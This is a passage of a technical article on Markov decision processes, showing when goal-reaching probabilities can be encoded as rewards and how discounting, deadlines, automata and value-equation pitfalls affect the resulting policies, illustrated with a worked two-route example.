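# When the probability of reaching a goal can replace a reward function in a Markov decision process, and what is lost

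## The question and the background it needs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Textbook examples include a robot arm that sorts objects, a controller that heats and stirs a vat of bacteria, and a robot that collects empty cans until its battery runs low. The bare model describes only what can happen, so it needs an aim before we can call one way of acting better than another.

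There are two common ways to specify the objective in a Markov decision process. A designer can assign numerical rewards to what happens along the way and ask for the largest expected total, or name the outcomes that count as success and ask for the largest probability of reaching one of them. The two objectives sometimes lead to the same behaviour, but they can also lead to different behaviour for reasons that are easy to miss in the formulas.

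The question matters in practice because people state many goals as conditions for success. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, restated several standard problems in reinforcement learning (in which programs learn to act by trial and error) without rewards. Driving a car up a hill becomes "eventually be at the top". A taxi problem becomes "eventually pick up the passenger, and after that eventually deliver them". They also point out how hard it is to assign comparable values to things that share no unit, such as a scuffed wall and a dropped fork. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, add that a tester can check a finished policy against a success condition.

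Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement learning algorithms require a reward that depends only on the latest step. A goal stated in another form therefore has to be translated into such a reward before those algorithms can use it.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". If that is right, the aim of reaching a certain state with high probability can always be restated as maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out axioms that a preference must satisfy for it to be expressible in this way, so the hypothesis is true of only some aims. Aims about probabilities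 make a good test because they already look so much like expected rewards.

### States, policies and rewards

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of being in state $s'$ one step later. These transition probabilities add up to 1 for each $s$ and $a$. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a restriction on the state. The designer must include in the state anything about the past that affects the future.

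A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The choice may depend only on the current state or also on what happened earlier, as in "try ten times, then do something else". Running a policy produces a history, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of states and actions. Because the transitions involve chance, one policy can produce many histories, and the policy and the MDP together determine the probability of each.

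A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each state, or to each state and action. The agent, meaning whatever follows the policy, is to maximise the expected sum

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the expectation averages over the histories that $\pi$ can produce. The number $J_R(\pi)$ is the value of the policy.

The discount factor γ in the formula lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late adds only about 0.35 to the sum. Discounting can also keep an endless sum finite. If an agent collects 1 at every step forever, its total is infinite without discounting but $1/(1-\gamma)$ with γ below 1. Setting γ to exactly 1 removes discounting, which is acceptable if the sum still makes sense, for instance because every run ends.

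To state an aim as a probability, the designer picks a goal set $G$, the states that count as success. The reaching probability of a policy is the chance that a run under it ever enters the goal set:

$$p(\pi) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in G \text{ for some } t).$$

An absorbing state is one that a run never leaves after entering it. The textbook chapter represents the end of a task as an absorbing state with zero reward, so that one formula covers both runs that end and runs that continue forever. A trap is an absorbing state, or a group of states with no exit, from which the goal set cannot be reached.

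### The two-route example

Take an MDP with three states: a start, a goal and a trap. The goal and the trap are absorbing, so the agent makes decisions only at the start, where it has two actions.

| Action at the start | To the goal | To the trap | Stay at the start | Chance of ever reaching the goal, if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| patient | $q$ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

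With Quick, the outcome is decided in one step. A try of Patient usually fails, but a failed try only uses up one step and leaves the agent at the start, where it can try again. The probability of still being at the start after $n$ patient tries is $0.9^n$, which is about 0.35 after ten tries and about 0.005 after fifty. This tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the probability of ever reaching the goal is exactly 1. On average the agent needs $1/q = 10$ tries.

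Judged by reaching probability, then, patient beats quick by 1 to 0.9. Nothing in that comparison counts the waiting.

The agent can also mix the routes. Suppose that at every visit to the start it picks quick with probability $x$ and patient otherwise. Each step then leads to the goal with probability $0.1 + 0.8x$ and to the trap with probability $0.1x$, and if neither happens the agent is back where it was. The reaching probability is the goal's share of the ways out:

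$$p(x) = \frac{0.1 + 0.8x}{0.1 + 0.9x}.$$

This probability falls steadily from 1 at $x = 0$ to 0.9 at $x = 1$. A fair coin toss at each step gives about 0.909, barely better than always choosing quick, because most exits from the start go through the quick route. A policy with memory can do better than the coin. If it tries patient up to ten times and chooses quick only if all ten fail, it reaches the goal with probability about 0.965. So even a process with three states has a range of policies for an aim to rank.

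### What it means for a reward to stand in for a probability

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes reward design as a conversation between a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function to get Bob to do it. The reward function is distinct from the task, and whether it conveys the task depends on how much of the task it has to preserve.

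The strictest standard requires that $J_R(\pi) = p(\pi)$ for every policy. Every value the agent computes for its reward is then also a probability of success. A reward can meet this standard. *J-P* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability of reaching a set of targets as an expected total reward, so the two are equal by definition for every policy.

Under a weaker standard, the values can be on any scale as long as they rank policies in the same order as the reaching probabilities. A policy with a higher reaching probability than another must also have a higher value, and policies with equal probabilities must have equal values.

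An even weaker condition is that the reward and the original aim have the same best policies, regardless of how the reward orders the rest. In practice, a designer can accept slightly less. Alur and colleagues require every policy that is best for the reward to be best for the original aim, but they allow the reward to rank some of the aim's other best policies lower.

We need a clearly bad option to distinguish these standards in the two-route example. For this comparison only, we add an action, "give up", that leads from the start straight into the trap, and set γ to 1.

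| Aim or reward | patient | quick | give up | Agreement with the reaching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching probability | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | |
| 1 on first entering the goal, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | equal values |
| −1 on entering the trap, otherwise 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | same ranking |
| −2 for choosing quick, −1 for choosing give up | 0 | −2 | −1 | same best policy only |

The goal reward is 1 on first entering the goal set and 0 otherwise. The trap penalty gives each policy a value equal to its probability of reaching the goal minus 1, because every run here eventually ends in the goal or the trap. The reward in the last row correctly makes patient the only best policy, but it ranks certain failure above a 90% chance of success.

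Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this last defect matters for two reasons. First, if a task is just one desired policy, the question of what rewards can express becomes almost trivial. A designer can make any deterministic policy optimal by penalising every departure from it. The last row does this, but it requires the designer to know the desired policy already. Second, nobody finds the best policy in complex environments. A robot's training stops at some imperfect policy, so the reward can steer training only if it ranks imperfect policies correctly.

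Abel and colleagues make a related point with a small grid world that contains a goal and a fire. The instruction "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stands still all day. Alice surely cares about the difference. They therefore also study tasks in which she sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, or ranks them in more detail.

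These are good reasons to want the same ranking of policies for a large learning problem. They matter much less for an MDP small enough to solve exactly, because if the solver is guaranteed to return a best policy, the order of the others is irrelevant.

### One known environment, or all of them

A second distinction cuts across all three standards. The designer may know the transition probabilities when writing the reward, or may not.

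The trap penalty ranks every policy correctly when $q = 0.1$, and would do so for any $q$ above zero. Now suppose that the patient route never leads to the goal, so that $q = 0$. An agent that always chooses patient then stays at the start forever. It never falls into the trap, so its value is still 0, the highest available, but its probability of reaching the goal has dropped from 1 to 0. Quick has a value of −0.1 and a reaching probability of 0.9. The same reward function therefore now ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The undiscounted goal reward still ranks them correctly, giving 0 to patient and 0.9 to quick.

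Littman and colleagues describe a case where adjusting the penalty does not help either. An agent wants to reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal, so it always fails. The other avoids bad states with probability $1-p$, but with probability $p$ it leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave. The second action is the right one for every $p$ below 1, because it has some chance of succeeding.

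Let the goal give a reward of 1, let each step in a bad state cost $r$, and let γ be 0.8. One certain step in a bad state counts as one unit of trouble. Being stuck there for ever counts as $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ units, which the slip probability then multiplies. Writing out both values shows that the agent prefers the risky action when

$$r\left(1 - \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\right) > \gamma p.$$

At $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 produces the right choice. At $p = 0.3$, the bracket is negative, so no penalty does. Only a reward of more than 0.48 per step in a bad state would produce the right choice, and that would cause other problems. The expected sum counts steps in bad states, whereas the aim was to have none.

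The impossibility depends on giving both bad states the same penalty. A designer who knew the layout could penalise the brief one heavily and the permanent one lightly. But that reward would be specific to one environment, and Littman and colleagues wanted a specification that would carry over to others. They compare a reward function to a program that should work on every input, with the MDP as the input.

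Alur and colleagues make this a formal requirement. A translation may use the states, the actions, the start state, the labels that mark which states count as success, and the aim itself. It may not use the transition probabilities, and any policy that is best under the translation must also be best for the original aim, whatever those probabilities are. This fits learning, where the agent can sample the environment by acting in it but doesn't know the transition probabilities.

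Abel et al. and Subramani et al. set a weaker requirement, since they let the designer choose a reward after seeing the environment. Their impossibility results are therefore stronger, because they hold even when the designer knows the transition probabilities. Their positive results are less useful to a designer who doesn't yet know those probabilities.

The answers for goal-reaching depend on this difference. For example, discounting the goal reward can make quick look better than patient. A designer can choose a discount factor that avoids this problem if they know that $q$ is 0.1, but not if they know nothing about $q$.

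## Which probability is meant, and the reward that expresses it exactly

A designer who wants to maximise the probability of success still has to define success. It could mean reaching the goal at some point, reaching it before a deadline, or spending most of the time there. In the two-route example, these definitions don't all favour the same route. Each can be expressed exactly as a reward, but often only if the agent tracks information that the original state leaves out.

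| Success means | What the state must also carry | Reward, without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| ever reaching the goal | nothing, if the goal is absorbing | 1 on first entry |
| reaching it within $k$ steps | the number of steps left | 1 on first entry, if it comes in time |
| reaching it without touching a bad state | whether the run has touched one | 1 on first entry, if it has not |
| never leaving the safe states | whether the run has left them | 1 at the start, −1 on first leaving |
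| being in preferred states, or taking preferred actions, as often as possible | nothing | 1 at each such step, divided by the number of steps |
| visiting several goals in order | the current stage | 1 on completing the last stage |
| ending with a running total of at least $V$ | the total so far and the steps left | 1 at the end, if the total is high enough |

### Ever reaching the goal

Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018), in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs*, turn a reaching probability into a total reward by making the goal absorbing and paying the goal reward on the step that enters it. If the run starts outside the goal and there is no discount, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

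$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in G \text{ for some } t).$$

The proof depends on whether a history enters $G$. If it never does, its total reward is 0. If it does, it collects 1 on entry and can't leave, so it never enters again and its total stays at 1. The expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the expected total reward is the probability of reaching $G$, which gives the equation for the altered MDP. The original MDP has the same reaching probability, because the two processes differ only after the first entry.

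We can also add up the expected rewards step by step. The expected reward at step $t$ is the probability that the run first enters the goal at that step. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines the probability of reaching a goal as this sum over first-entry times. For the patient route the sum is $0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + \dots = 1$. For the quick route it has a single term, 0.9.

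The proof assumes nothing about how the policy picks its actions, so it also covers policies that choose at random or depend on past states and actions. It doesn't use the transition probabilities either, so it holds in every environment. The goal reward therefore meets the strictest standard, which is that its value equals the goal probability for every policy.

This also helps an agent that is unsure which environment it is in. Arming and colleagues study MDPs with unknown parameters, such as a fault rate, and assume a probability distribution over their values. For each value, the expected reward equals the probability of reaching the goal, so their averages over the distribution are equal too. The best policy may need memory even though the reward doesn't need it, because earlier failures are evidence about the parameter.

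The reward for entering the goal depends on the next state, whereas many formulas attach rewards to a state, or to a state and an action. A designer could average over the next state and set $R(s,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s,a)$ for each $s$ outside the goal, but that requires knowing the transition probabilities. Batz and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a sink, an extra absorbing state with zero reward. Every goal state gives a reward of 1 and then leads to the sink, so a run can receive the reward only once. This also gives a run that starts in the goal a value of 1, while a reward for entering would give it 0.

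### Reaching the goal by a deadline

For a deadline of $k$ steps, Arming and colleagues keep the same reward function but sum only the first $k$ rewards. The same proof works, since a history's rewards now sum to 1 exactly when it reaches the goal by the deadline.

The agent does need a clock. Let $v_k$ be the best probability of reaching the goal from the start of the two-route example with $k$ steps left. With no steps left it is 0, and otherwise

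$$v_k = \max(0.9,\; 0.1 + 0.9\,v_{k-1}).$$

The first number inside the bracket is the value of quick, and the second is the value of patient followed by the best continuation. With one step left, quick is better because patient gives only 0.1. With two steps left, patient gives $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$, which is more than 0.9, and it remains better for every larger $k$. The best policy is to try patient until the last step, then switch to quick. It fails only if every patient try fails and the quick route then ends in the trap, so $v_k = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.9^{k-1}$.

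| Policy, with ten steps available | Probability of reaching the goal in time |
|---|---|
| always patient | 0.651 |
| always quick | 0.900 |
| quick with probability 0.36 at every step, otherwise patient | 0.911 |
| patient nine times, then quick | 0.961 |

The coin-tossing policy in the third row is the best of those that depend only on the original state. Including the clock in the state therefore adds about five percentage points, but makes the state space roughly $k$ times as large.

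Always choosing patient, the best policy without a deadline, is the worst policy in this table. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) notes that in general no policy is best for all finite deadlines. Without a deadline, a finite MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

When someone knows that the process will last a long time but not how long, one proposed compromise is to compare policies by which one "overtakes" the other. A policy overtakes another if, for every deadline from some point onwards, it is more likely to have reached the goal. "Always patient" overtakes "always quick" at 22 steps and "nine patient tries, then quick" at 31. Yet for any particular deadline, a policy that saves quick for the last step still does better than "always patient", so an agent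 that can tell how many steps remain should use that information.

### Avoiding bad states

Often the goal only counts if the agent reaches it without touching a bad state. Making the bad states absorbing too, with no reward, prevents a run that touches one from ever collecting the goal reward, so the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the goal before any bad state. If the real environment lets the agent continue after touching a bad state, one bit of memory serves the same purpose by recording whether the run has already failed.

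That bit solves the problem Littman and colleagues raised, that no single penalty for bad states works at every slip probability $p$. With it, the action that always passes through a bad state has value 0, and the action that may slip has value $1-p$, which is higher for every $p$ below 1.

There can be infinitely many states. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) gives an example on a line, with the target between −1 and 1 and a safe region from −3 to 3. At each step the controller shifts the position by up to 1 in either direction, and then standard normal noise shifts it again. If only one step counts, the best action is the one most likely to land in the target. From position 2, that action is to shift to 1, which succeeds with probability 0.48.

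Sometimes the aim is to stay in safe states forever rather than to reach a goal. The probability of staying safe is 1 minus the probability of ever leaving those states. A reward of 1 at the start and −1 on first leaving therefore has an expected total equal to the probability of staying safe. The designer can drop the initial reward, because this lowers every policy's value by 1 and doesn't change their ranking.

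The trap penalty from the first section's comparison of rewards expresses a safety aim, "never fall into the trap". Avoiding the trap is the same as reaching the goal only if every run ends in one or the other. The penalty therefore failed when the patient route reached neither.

### Being in the right place as often as possible

A thermostat or a guard robot has an ongoing task, and its designer may want it to spend as much of its time as possible in preferred states or taking preferred actions. The reward for this goal is 1 for every preferred state-action pair and 0 for all others. Over a fixed number of steps, the expected total reward divided by the number of steps is the expected share of time spent in preferred pairs.

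Similarly, with a discount factor, if the run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, then $(1-\gamma)J_R(\pi)$ is exactly the probability that it stops on a preferred pair. This equals the total discounted visit frequency of those pairs. For the undiscounted long-run share of steps spent on preferred pairs, the designer uses the average reward instead of a sum.

This aim and the aim of arriving by a deadline can favor different policies, even for the same goal. We can compare always choosing patient with always choosing quick by the expected share of steps after which the agent is at the goal. Over ten steps, that share is 90% for quick and 41% for patient. Patient is more likely to have arrived by any deadline of 22 steps or more, but its share is larger only for runs of 90 steps or more, because its late arrivals leave it much less time at the goal.

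The construction maximizes the share of time spent at the goal. A designer who wants a particular share, such as a third of the time in each of three rooms, is trying to match a target distribution, which a reward of 1 per visit doesn't express.

### Visiting goals in order

In the taxi problem, if the state records only the taxi's position, no reward on states can express that the pick-up must come before the delivery. A taxi would receive the reward at the destination even if it arrived empty. The best direction at a junction also depends on whether the passenger is on board.

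The usual remedy is to pair the MDP with a small automaton, which has a few states of its own and updates its state after each step. For the taxi, these states are the stages "to collect", "carrying" and "done". The automaton moves from "to collect" to "carrying" when the taxi picks up the passenger, and from "carrying" to "done" when the taxi reaches the destination. The paired process has states $(s, u)$, where $s$ is the state of the MDP and $u$ is the stage. The task is complete when the process reaches any pair whose stage is "done", so the goal reward and its proof apply again.

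Alur and colleagues use a version called a reward machine, an automaton that also gives rewards depending on its stage. They show that the pairing requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities. The learner takes a step in the original environment, looks at the new state, and updates the stage by a fixed rule. A policy for the paired process becomes a policy with a few stages of memory in the original process. They also describe machines that read only labels such as "passenger on board", so one machine can work on many maps.

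The automaton needs only $n+1$ stages if the agent must visit $n$ goals in a fixed order. If the agent may visit them in any order, the automaton needs $2^n$ stages, one for each set of goals already visited.

Arming and colleagues mention that the method extends to every "omega-regular" property, a broad class of rules about infinite runs that finite automata can check. The highest probability of satisfying such a rule can be found by computing the highest probability of reaching a set of states in a paired process. The class includes goals that must be visited infinitely often, for which the set to reach is a group of states where the agent can keep satisfying the rule for ever.

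### Bringing a running total above a target

In the last reading, the rewards are numerical but the objective is a probability. Someone driving to the airport, for example, cares much more about the chance of catching the plane than about the expected travel time. Xu and Mannor study this objective in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* for runs of a fixed length $T$. The agent collects random rewards with total $X$ and must maximise $\Pr(X \geq V)$ for a given target $V$.

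In a two-step example, the agent has to keep track of its total reward to have the best chance of reaching the target, a total of at least 0. The first step gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a gamble that gives +1 or −2 with equal probability. Always playing safe succeeds with probability 0.5, and so does always gambling. Playing safe after +1 and gambling after −1 succeeds with probability 0.75.

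The better policy achieves this gain but lowers the expected total to −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent always plays safe. After a loss, the agent has already missed the target, so a further loss doesn't change the probability of success.

A reward can express this probability exactly if the state includes the total so far. Xu and Mannor replace each state $s$ with pairs $(s, C)$, where $C$ is that total, and give a reward of 1 at the end if $C \geq V$ and 0 otherwise, with no rewards before the end. They prove that an optimal policy can choose actions using only the time, the original state and the total, and that randomizing doesn't improve on it.

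Xu and Mannor prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof converts the knapsack problem into an MDP. The knapsack problem is to decide whether some selection of items, each with a value $v_i$ and a weight $w_i$, has a total value of at least $V$ and a total weight of at most $W$.

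In the MDP, the items come up one by one. Skipping an item gives no reward and carries no risk. Taking item $i$ gives a reward of $v_i$, but the run continues only with probability $2^{-w_i}$. Otherwise it enters a bad state with a penalty so large that the total can't reach $V$. The probability of surviving every choice is the product of these probabilities, or 2 to the power of minus the total weight of the items taken. A policy therefore reaches total $V$ with probability at least $2^{-W}$ exactly when the items it takes solve the knapsack problem.

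The hardness result is consistent with the exact construction because the enlarged MDP can be very large. If rewards are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$, it has on the order of $TK$ copies of every original state. Solving it takes time polynomial in $K$, not in the number of digits in $K$. This is practical when the rewards are small whole numbers.

Xu and Mannor round other rewards to a grid. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, their method finds a policy whose chance of reaching $V$ is at least as high as any policy's chance of reaching $V + \varepsilon$. The running time grows polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$.

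*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) applies the same kind of memory to discounted totals and a wider range of aims. It adds a "stock" to the state, which is the sum of the rewards so far, rescaled at each step to make up for the discount. Adding the stock to the future rewards then gives the original total, up to a known factor. With discount functions other than powers of a single γ, that factor depends on the time step, so the policy must depend on the time step as well as the stock.

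### Paying at every visit

The most common mistake with the goal reward is to give it on every visit to the goal instead of only the first. Suppose one policy visits the goal three times with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches it, while another visits it once for certain. With a reward of 1 per visit, their values are 1.5 and 1, so the agent prefers the first policy even though it fails to reach the goal half the time.

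The sum is now the expected number of visits to the goal. Maximizing it is right only if the agent should be at the goal as often as possible, rather than just reach it. The easiest symptom to spot is a value above 1, which no probability can have. The agent also leaves the goal in order to enter it again.

A related mistake is to make the goal absorbing but give a reward for every step spent there. Without a discount, any policy with some chance of reaching the goal then has infinite value, so the patient and quick policies have the same value. Both problems go away if the run ends at the goal, if the goal leads to a sink that gives no reward, or if the state includes a bit that records whether the reward has already been given.

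### A value equation with too many solutions

Programs usually find the best policy by solving an equation for the value of each state. For reaching probabilities, the value is 1 in the goal, and elsewhere

$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s').$$

*Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) points out two properties that most solution methods rely on: the value equation has only one solution, and an agent that always picks an action with the highest value in that solution behaves optimally. Discounted MDPs have both properties, but goal probabilities without a discount can lack both.

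In the two-route example, the equation for the trap reduces to $v(\text{trap}) = v(\text{trap})$, which every number satisfies. If a program settles on 1 there, quick appears to be worth $0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1$ and ties with patient. Setting the trap to 0 by hand repairs this case but not every case. Let the patient route be broken, with $q = 0$. The equation for the start is then

$$v(\text{start}) = \max(0.9,\; v(\text{start})),$$

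and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. The true value is 0.9, because only quick ever gets anywhere.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that setting every state to 1 is always a solution, but the correct solution is the smallest non-negative one. The deadline calculation shows why. It starts with 0 everywhere outside the goal and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to the values. After $k$ rounds, each value is the best probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. In the two-route example, these probabilities are 0.9, 0.91, 0.919 and so on, rising towards 1.

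Now let $w$ be any non-negative solution. It is at least as large as the starting iterate, which is zero everywhere. The right-hand side takes only averages and maxima, so it preserves this inequality each time it is applied. Applying it to $w$ gives $w$ again, because $w$ is a solution, so $w$ is at least as large as every iterate. It is therefore at least as large as their limit, which is the true reaching probability.

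So a program that starts at 0 converges to the right answer, while one that starts at 1 never changes its values. For the probability of staying safe, the correct solution is the largest one with values up to 1, so the program should start from 1.

When iteration starts from 0, every intermediate result is too low by an unknown amount. The problem comes from end components, which are groups of states where the agent can stay forever by choosing suitable actions. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes how to remove them. For the highest reaching probability, a program merges the groups that the agent can't leave into a losing sink and shrinks each of the others to a single state. The equation then has one solution, and iteration finds it from any starting values. A program can therefore iterate up from 0 and down from 1 until the two results nearly meet.

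Kolobov, Mausam and Weld do the repair during the calculation. Their program iterates until the values settle, then examines the graph of all the actions that look best and removes any traps in it. If that changes the values, it iterates again.

The software itself may also contain errors, so Chatterjee and colleagues attach a certificate to each answer, a short proof that a separate program can check. An upper bound is easy to certify. The checker applies the right-hand side once to the proposed values, and if none of them rises, they are all at or above the true probabilities.

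A one-step test is not enough to verify a lower bound. With the broken patient route, the false claim that the start is worth 1 passes the one-step test for lower bounds, since the agent can stay where it is and keep a value of 1. The checker therefore also requires a finite distance to the goal, using only actions that preserve the claimed value. The claim fails because no such path exists here. When Chatterjee and colleagues built certificates into Storm, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, the checks helped them find bugs in their own code.

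### Waiting for ever

Correct values do not guarantee correct behaviour. Suppose the agent in the two-route example has an extra action, "wait", that leaves it at the start. The start has the value 1, because the agent can reach the goal with certainty from there. Patient preserves this value, since $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1$, but so does waiting. An agent that picks any action with the highest value may therefore wait at every step, and its probability of reaching the goal is then 0 even though its values remain accurate.

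Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, prove that a best policy uses only actions that preserve the value. The converse fails, and we can write down exactly what is missing. For any policy that uses only such actions, after $t$ steps,

$$v(s_0) = \Pr(\text{goal reached by } t) + \mathbb{E}\left[v(s_t)\,;\, \text{goal not yet reached}\right].$$

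The last term is the expected value on runs that haven't arrived yet. The policy is optimal if this term shrinks to zero. Under the patient policy the term is $0.9^t$, which shrinks to zero, but under endless waiting it stays at 1.

In a milder form of the problem, the agent takes many more steps than it needs to. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested Storm on a version of Frozen Lake, a grid in which a robot must reach a gem without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. Storm returned a policy that maximized the probability of reaching the gem but took 345 steps on average to get there. Another policy with the same probability took 34. Walking randomly in areas without holes doesn't lower the probability of reaching the gem, so the objective doesn't discourage it.

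Their remedy is to first compute the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state and delete every action that would lower it. Among the remaining policies that achieve this probability, they then look for the one that takes the fewest expected steps on runs that reach the goal. This rules out waiting for ever. If speed doesn't matter, the agent can follow a simpler rule and take any remaining action that lies on a shortest path to the goal through such actions. In a finite MDP, every state from which the goal can be reached then has some chance of success within a bounded number of steps, so the agent can't wait for ever in those states.

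With infinitely many states, better tie-breaking may not help, because there may be no best policy. Batz and colleagues give an example in which the agent can take a reward now or postpone it, and each postponement makes the reward larger. Every policy that eventually takes the reward does worse than one that waits a little longer, and always postponing earns nothing.

Uncertainty about the environment can cause the same problem even in the two-route example. Suppose the patient route works with $q = 0.1$ or is broken with $q = 0$, each with probability one half, and the agent can't tell which. If it tries patient $n$ times and then chooses quick, it succeeds with probability $0.95 - 0.05 \times 0.9^n$. One more patient try always raises this probability, but an agent that never switches to quick succeeds only half the time. No policy attains the limit of 0.95, so the designer has to accept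 one that comes close, such as fifty patient tries followed by quick.

A discount factor below 1 would remove the tie between patient and waiting, because being at the start now would have a higher value than being there one step later. It would also give the value equation a single solution, but the value would no longer be the probability of reaching the goal.

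## What a discount factor does to a goal objective

Discounting the goal reward is convenient, but it changes the objective from the probability of ever reaching the goal to the probability of reaching it before the run stops at random. The chance of stopping at each step is one minus the discount factor.

### Racing a random clock

Let $N$ be the step on which a run first enters the goal set, with $N = \infty$ if it never does. The goal reward is 1 on that step, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma^{N-1}$. The value of a policy is therefore

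$$V_\gamma(\pi) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{n-1} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(N = n).$$

The discount can be replaced by a clock that stops the run with probability $1-\gamma$ before every step after the first, independently of what happens in the MDP. The clock is still running at step $n$ with probability $\gamma^{n-1}$, so the probability that the agent first reaches the goal on step $n$ with the clock still running is $\gamma^{n-1}\Pr_\pi(N = n)$. Summing over $n$ gives the formula above, so $V_\gamma(\pi)$ is the probability of reaching the goal before the clock stops the run.

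*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* derives this reading for a controller that must reach a target before leaving a safe region. It also points out that discounting rewards speed only on successful runs, because a failed run scores 0 whether it fails at once or after a thousand steps.

On average the clock allows $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. With a fixed deadline, the agent in the two-route example had to count steps to switch to quick at the end. With the random clock, the expected time left is the same however long the run has lasted, so counting steps gains nothing, and either "always patient" or "always quick" is a best policy. This is why discounting takes much less computation than a deadline.

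A discount factor can represent a real chance of failure. If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down before each step, then discounting with γ = 0.99 gives the true probability that it reaches its goal. If the robot can't break down, discounting still treats it as if it could, and the robot will take real risks to arrive sooner. At γ = 0.99, if immediate arrival is worth 1, certain arrival ten steps later is worth 0.904 and eleven steps later is worth 0.895. The robot will therefore accept a 10% chance of permanent failure to save eleven steps, but not to save ten.

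The same quantity appears in work on side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability of a state as the highest expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to reach it. At γ = 1, this is the highest probability of reaching the state, and a penalty for lost reachability applies only to changes that the agent can't reliably undo. Discounting extends the penalty to changes that merely take time to undo.

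### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

In the two-route example, quick either arrives on the first step or never arrives, so its value is 0.9 for every γ. Patient arrives on step $n$ with probability $q(1-q)^{n-1}$, which makes its value a geometric series:

$$V_\gamma(\text{patient}) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} q(1-q)^{n-1}\gamma^{n-1} = \frac{q}{1-(1-q)\gamma}.$$

| γ | Average steps before the clock stops | quick | patient, $q = 0.1$ | patient, $q = 0.01$ |
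|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.690 | 0.168 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.503 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The patient policy is more likely to reach the goal in both environments, but at γ = 0.99 it has the higher expected discounted reward only when $q = 0.1$. When $q = 0.01$, the quick policy's expected discounted reward is much higher.

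Setting the two values equal gives the threshold. Patient wins when

$$\gamma > \frac{0.9 - q}{0.9(1-q)}.$$

The threshold is 80/81, or about 0.988, for $q = 0.1$ and about 0.9989 for $q = 0.01$. Equivalently, the clock must allow more than $9(1-q)/q$ steps on average, which is nine times the expected number of failed patient tries. This bound is 81 steps when $q = 0.1$ and 891 when $q = 0.01$.

The nine comes from the odds that quick succeeds, 0.9 to 0.1. If the shortcut is safer, γ must be closer to 1 before the agent declines it. For example, if quick succeeded with probability 0.99, the odds would be 99 to 1, and the clock would have to allow more than 891 steps even with $q = 0.1$.

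When transitions are deterministic, a policy that maximizes a discounted goal reward will reach the goal if it is reachable. Each deterministic policy either reaches the goal on a known step $n$ and has return $\gamma^{n-1}$, or never reaches it and has return 0. Since $\gamma^{n-1}$ is positive and shrinks as $n$ grows, the best policy takes the shortest route to the goal.

### Penalising every step instead

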